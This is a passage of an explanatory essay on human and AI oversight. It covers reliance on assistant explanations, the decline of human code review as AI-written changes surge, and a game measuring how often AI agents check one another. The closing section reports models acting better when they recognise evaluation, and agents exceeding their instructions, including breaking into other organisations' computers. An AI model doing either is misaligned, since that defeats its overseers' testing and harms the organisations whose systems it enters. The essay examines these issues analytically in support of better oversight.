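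Lumbroso contrasts these projects with criminal sentencing in Virginia, where a form showed judges when a risk score favoured an alternative to prison. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, and the state counted both choices as compliant. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, a gap that compliance counts could not reveal. Lumbroso doesn't claim that requiring reasons would have narrowed it; people who have to justify a decision afterwards may just become better at justifying it.

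### Explanations and sources

Giving people reasons is useful only if it helps them tell good work from bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether it does with 308 American adults. Participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

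| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 46% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 49% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But in every row, a participant's acceptance of an answer was almost no evidence that it was right. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Acceptance would presumably be more informative on easier questions.

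Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted about 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. They usually either missed the contradiction or accepted the answer despite it.

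Sources also help only modestly. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Participants rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a source and 24% when they had sources but didn't open them, though those who opened them may already have been more careful. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources chatbots cite.

For a programmer, the closest equivalent to a source is the changed code, or a test that failed before the change and passes after it. Kim and colleagues didn't study programming, and they warn that their results may not apply to other tasks. Programmers know more about their work than most people know about South American populations, but they may also have far more to read.

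### Too much code to review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them made. The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and nearly 200,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI. There were about three times as many changes as in early 2025, but only one and a half times as many people reviewing them.

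The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while people continued to approve about half of all changes without comment. Automated reviewers took on much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. A silent approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because the reviewer may have read a simple change carefully and found nothing to say. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers took AI's work seriously. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

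The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but people undo a change only when somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were checking. The study also did not directly measure service failures or how hard the code had become to maintain. It covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have fared differently.

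Publicly available projects show a similar strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, both for changes with signs of AI use and for those without. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of declining attention. But by the end of the period, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so the rate could have fallen by about this much even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever but covering less of the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

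Developers who approve an assistant's work without reading it don't necessarily trust the assistant. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers who measure trust by how often developers accept suggestions. Many developers use these tools while doubting their accuracy, and may accept a suggestion because a deadline is close. They may also rely on later tests and reviews to catch mistakes. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering", because weak trust in the assistant's output turns into stronger trust in the process around it. That can be reasonable if the process is good, but a developer may leave the checking to a reviewer who approves the change on the assumption that the developer has already checked it.

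Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, which seems too strong. A programmer who has timed the login page and tried it with a wrong password has good reason to approve what she tested, even if she couldn't explain the code. Her lack of understanding matters more for faults she didn't think to test for, such as a password left readable in a log.

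One proposed remedy is for independent auditors to choose pieces of work and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company must hold back everything that depends on it until somebody can. If staff don't understand a quarter of the work they have approved, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one case. If they don't understand 5% of it, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. No company has tried this. A team could pass by giving a fluent account of a faulty design, since the audit tests the team's explanation rather than the software. The audits would at least help to distinguish silent approvals given after some thought from those given without any.

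### When agents check one another

In larger systems, agents also approve other agents' work. Lumbroso worries about chains in which each agent learns what the one above it will accept and passes on an endorsement that the next must take on trust. Such chains resemble Coady's series of witnesses vouching for one another. How much each agent checks its partners therefore affects the whole system.

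Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this in June with a game. Four agents each know the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and they escape if one of them volunteers the correct combination of answers. Agents A, B and C all run on the model under study, while D follows a script that decides when its answer is wrong. The agents can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent may do one of three things:

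- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a combination, which saves the surviving agents if it is right and eliminates the volunteer if it is wrong;
- pass.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. An agent that decides not to check a partner therefore saves a coin but risks relying on a wrong answer. Some models check much more than others whatever their partners are like, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory of earlier games. With memory and a partner that was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. (Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether the small drop for a sixth model, GPT-5.4-mini, could be due to chance.)

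These totals include checks on all teammates. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on D, or roughly one check in five games, so most of the drop must come from fewer checks on the other agents. Games that end sooner also leave less time for checking. The main evidence that models respond to a particular partner is how they behaved after D made a mistake. When D was wrong in the first game, about 48% of GPT-5.1's later checks were on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted similarly, while the two larger Claude models rechecked the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake.

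Chen argues that this amounts to trust because the models check less after a good record, respond to particular partners, and take a real risk when they don't check. The puzzles change every game, so knowing the answers already can't be why a model stopped checking D. The experiment deals well with one objection to studies of code review, since every check costs the same and no agent faces a deadline.

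The label would fit on Ferrario's account, which measures trust partly by how little people monitor what they rely on, but not on most of the others. Keren's nervous shop owner, who forgot to switch on the camera, also checked less than she might have, but she didn't trust her employee. D has made no commitment, and no agent in the game is in a position to feel betrayed. Chen explicitly leaves aside trust in the fuller human sense. Reliance that adjusts to a partner's record is probably a better description of what the game measures. This is still worth knowing, because an agent that never adjusts will waste effort, and one that adjusts too readily will pass on other agents' mistakes.

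The game also rewards agents that stop checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst in every version, and 99% of its eliminations came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. But the rules punish hesitation with elimination, and D was wrong in at most three games out of eleven. Agents that rarely check would do much worse with a partner that behaved well until the others relied on it and then failed when it mattered most.

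### Good conduct under test

Chen suggests that developers could measure these tendencies before they release a model. This assumes the model will behave in use as it did in the test. Workers reveal less about themselves when they know someone is watching, and the same may be true of models. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and behave better when they do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. The UK AI Security Institute also reported agents exceeding their instructions in simulations.

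Some of this misconduct happened during tests, so tests can clearly reveal bad conduct. If an agent attacks a system it had no permission to touch, that is hard to explain away as an effect of the test. Tests are less good at ruling out bad conduct, because an agent that behaves well in them may do so only in situations that resemble a test.

A company can test a software agent more thoroughly than a human worker, because it can give the agent the same job a thousand times with a fresh start each time. But even a thousand clean results leave some doubt. An agent that exceeded its instructions in 0.3% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without doing so. A company that gave it 100,000 tasks a month could expect about 300 violations a month. Further tests would reduce this uncertainty, but only for tasks like those in the tests. If the agent behaves differently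 when it recognises a test, another 10,000 clean results of the same kind would be no evidence of how it behaves in the rest of its work.

Developers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by basing them on real work. Lumbroso's proposed test partly does this by reusing instructions that someone actually gave the agent. A company can also avoid setting up tests by logging ordinary tasks and examining a random sample afterwards. But a log may contain thousands of commands, and the reader has to understand them well enough to recognise the ones the agent should not have run.
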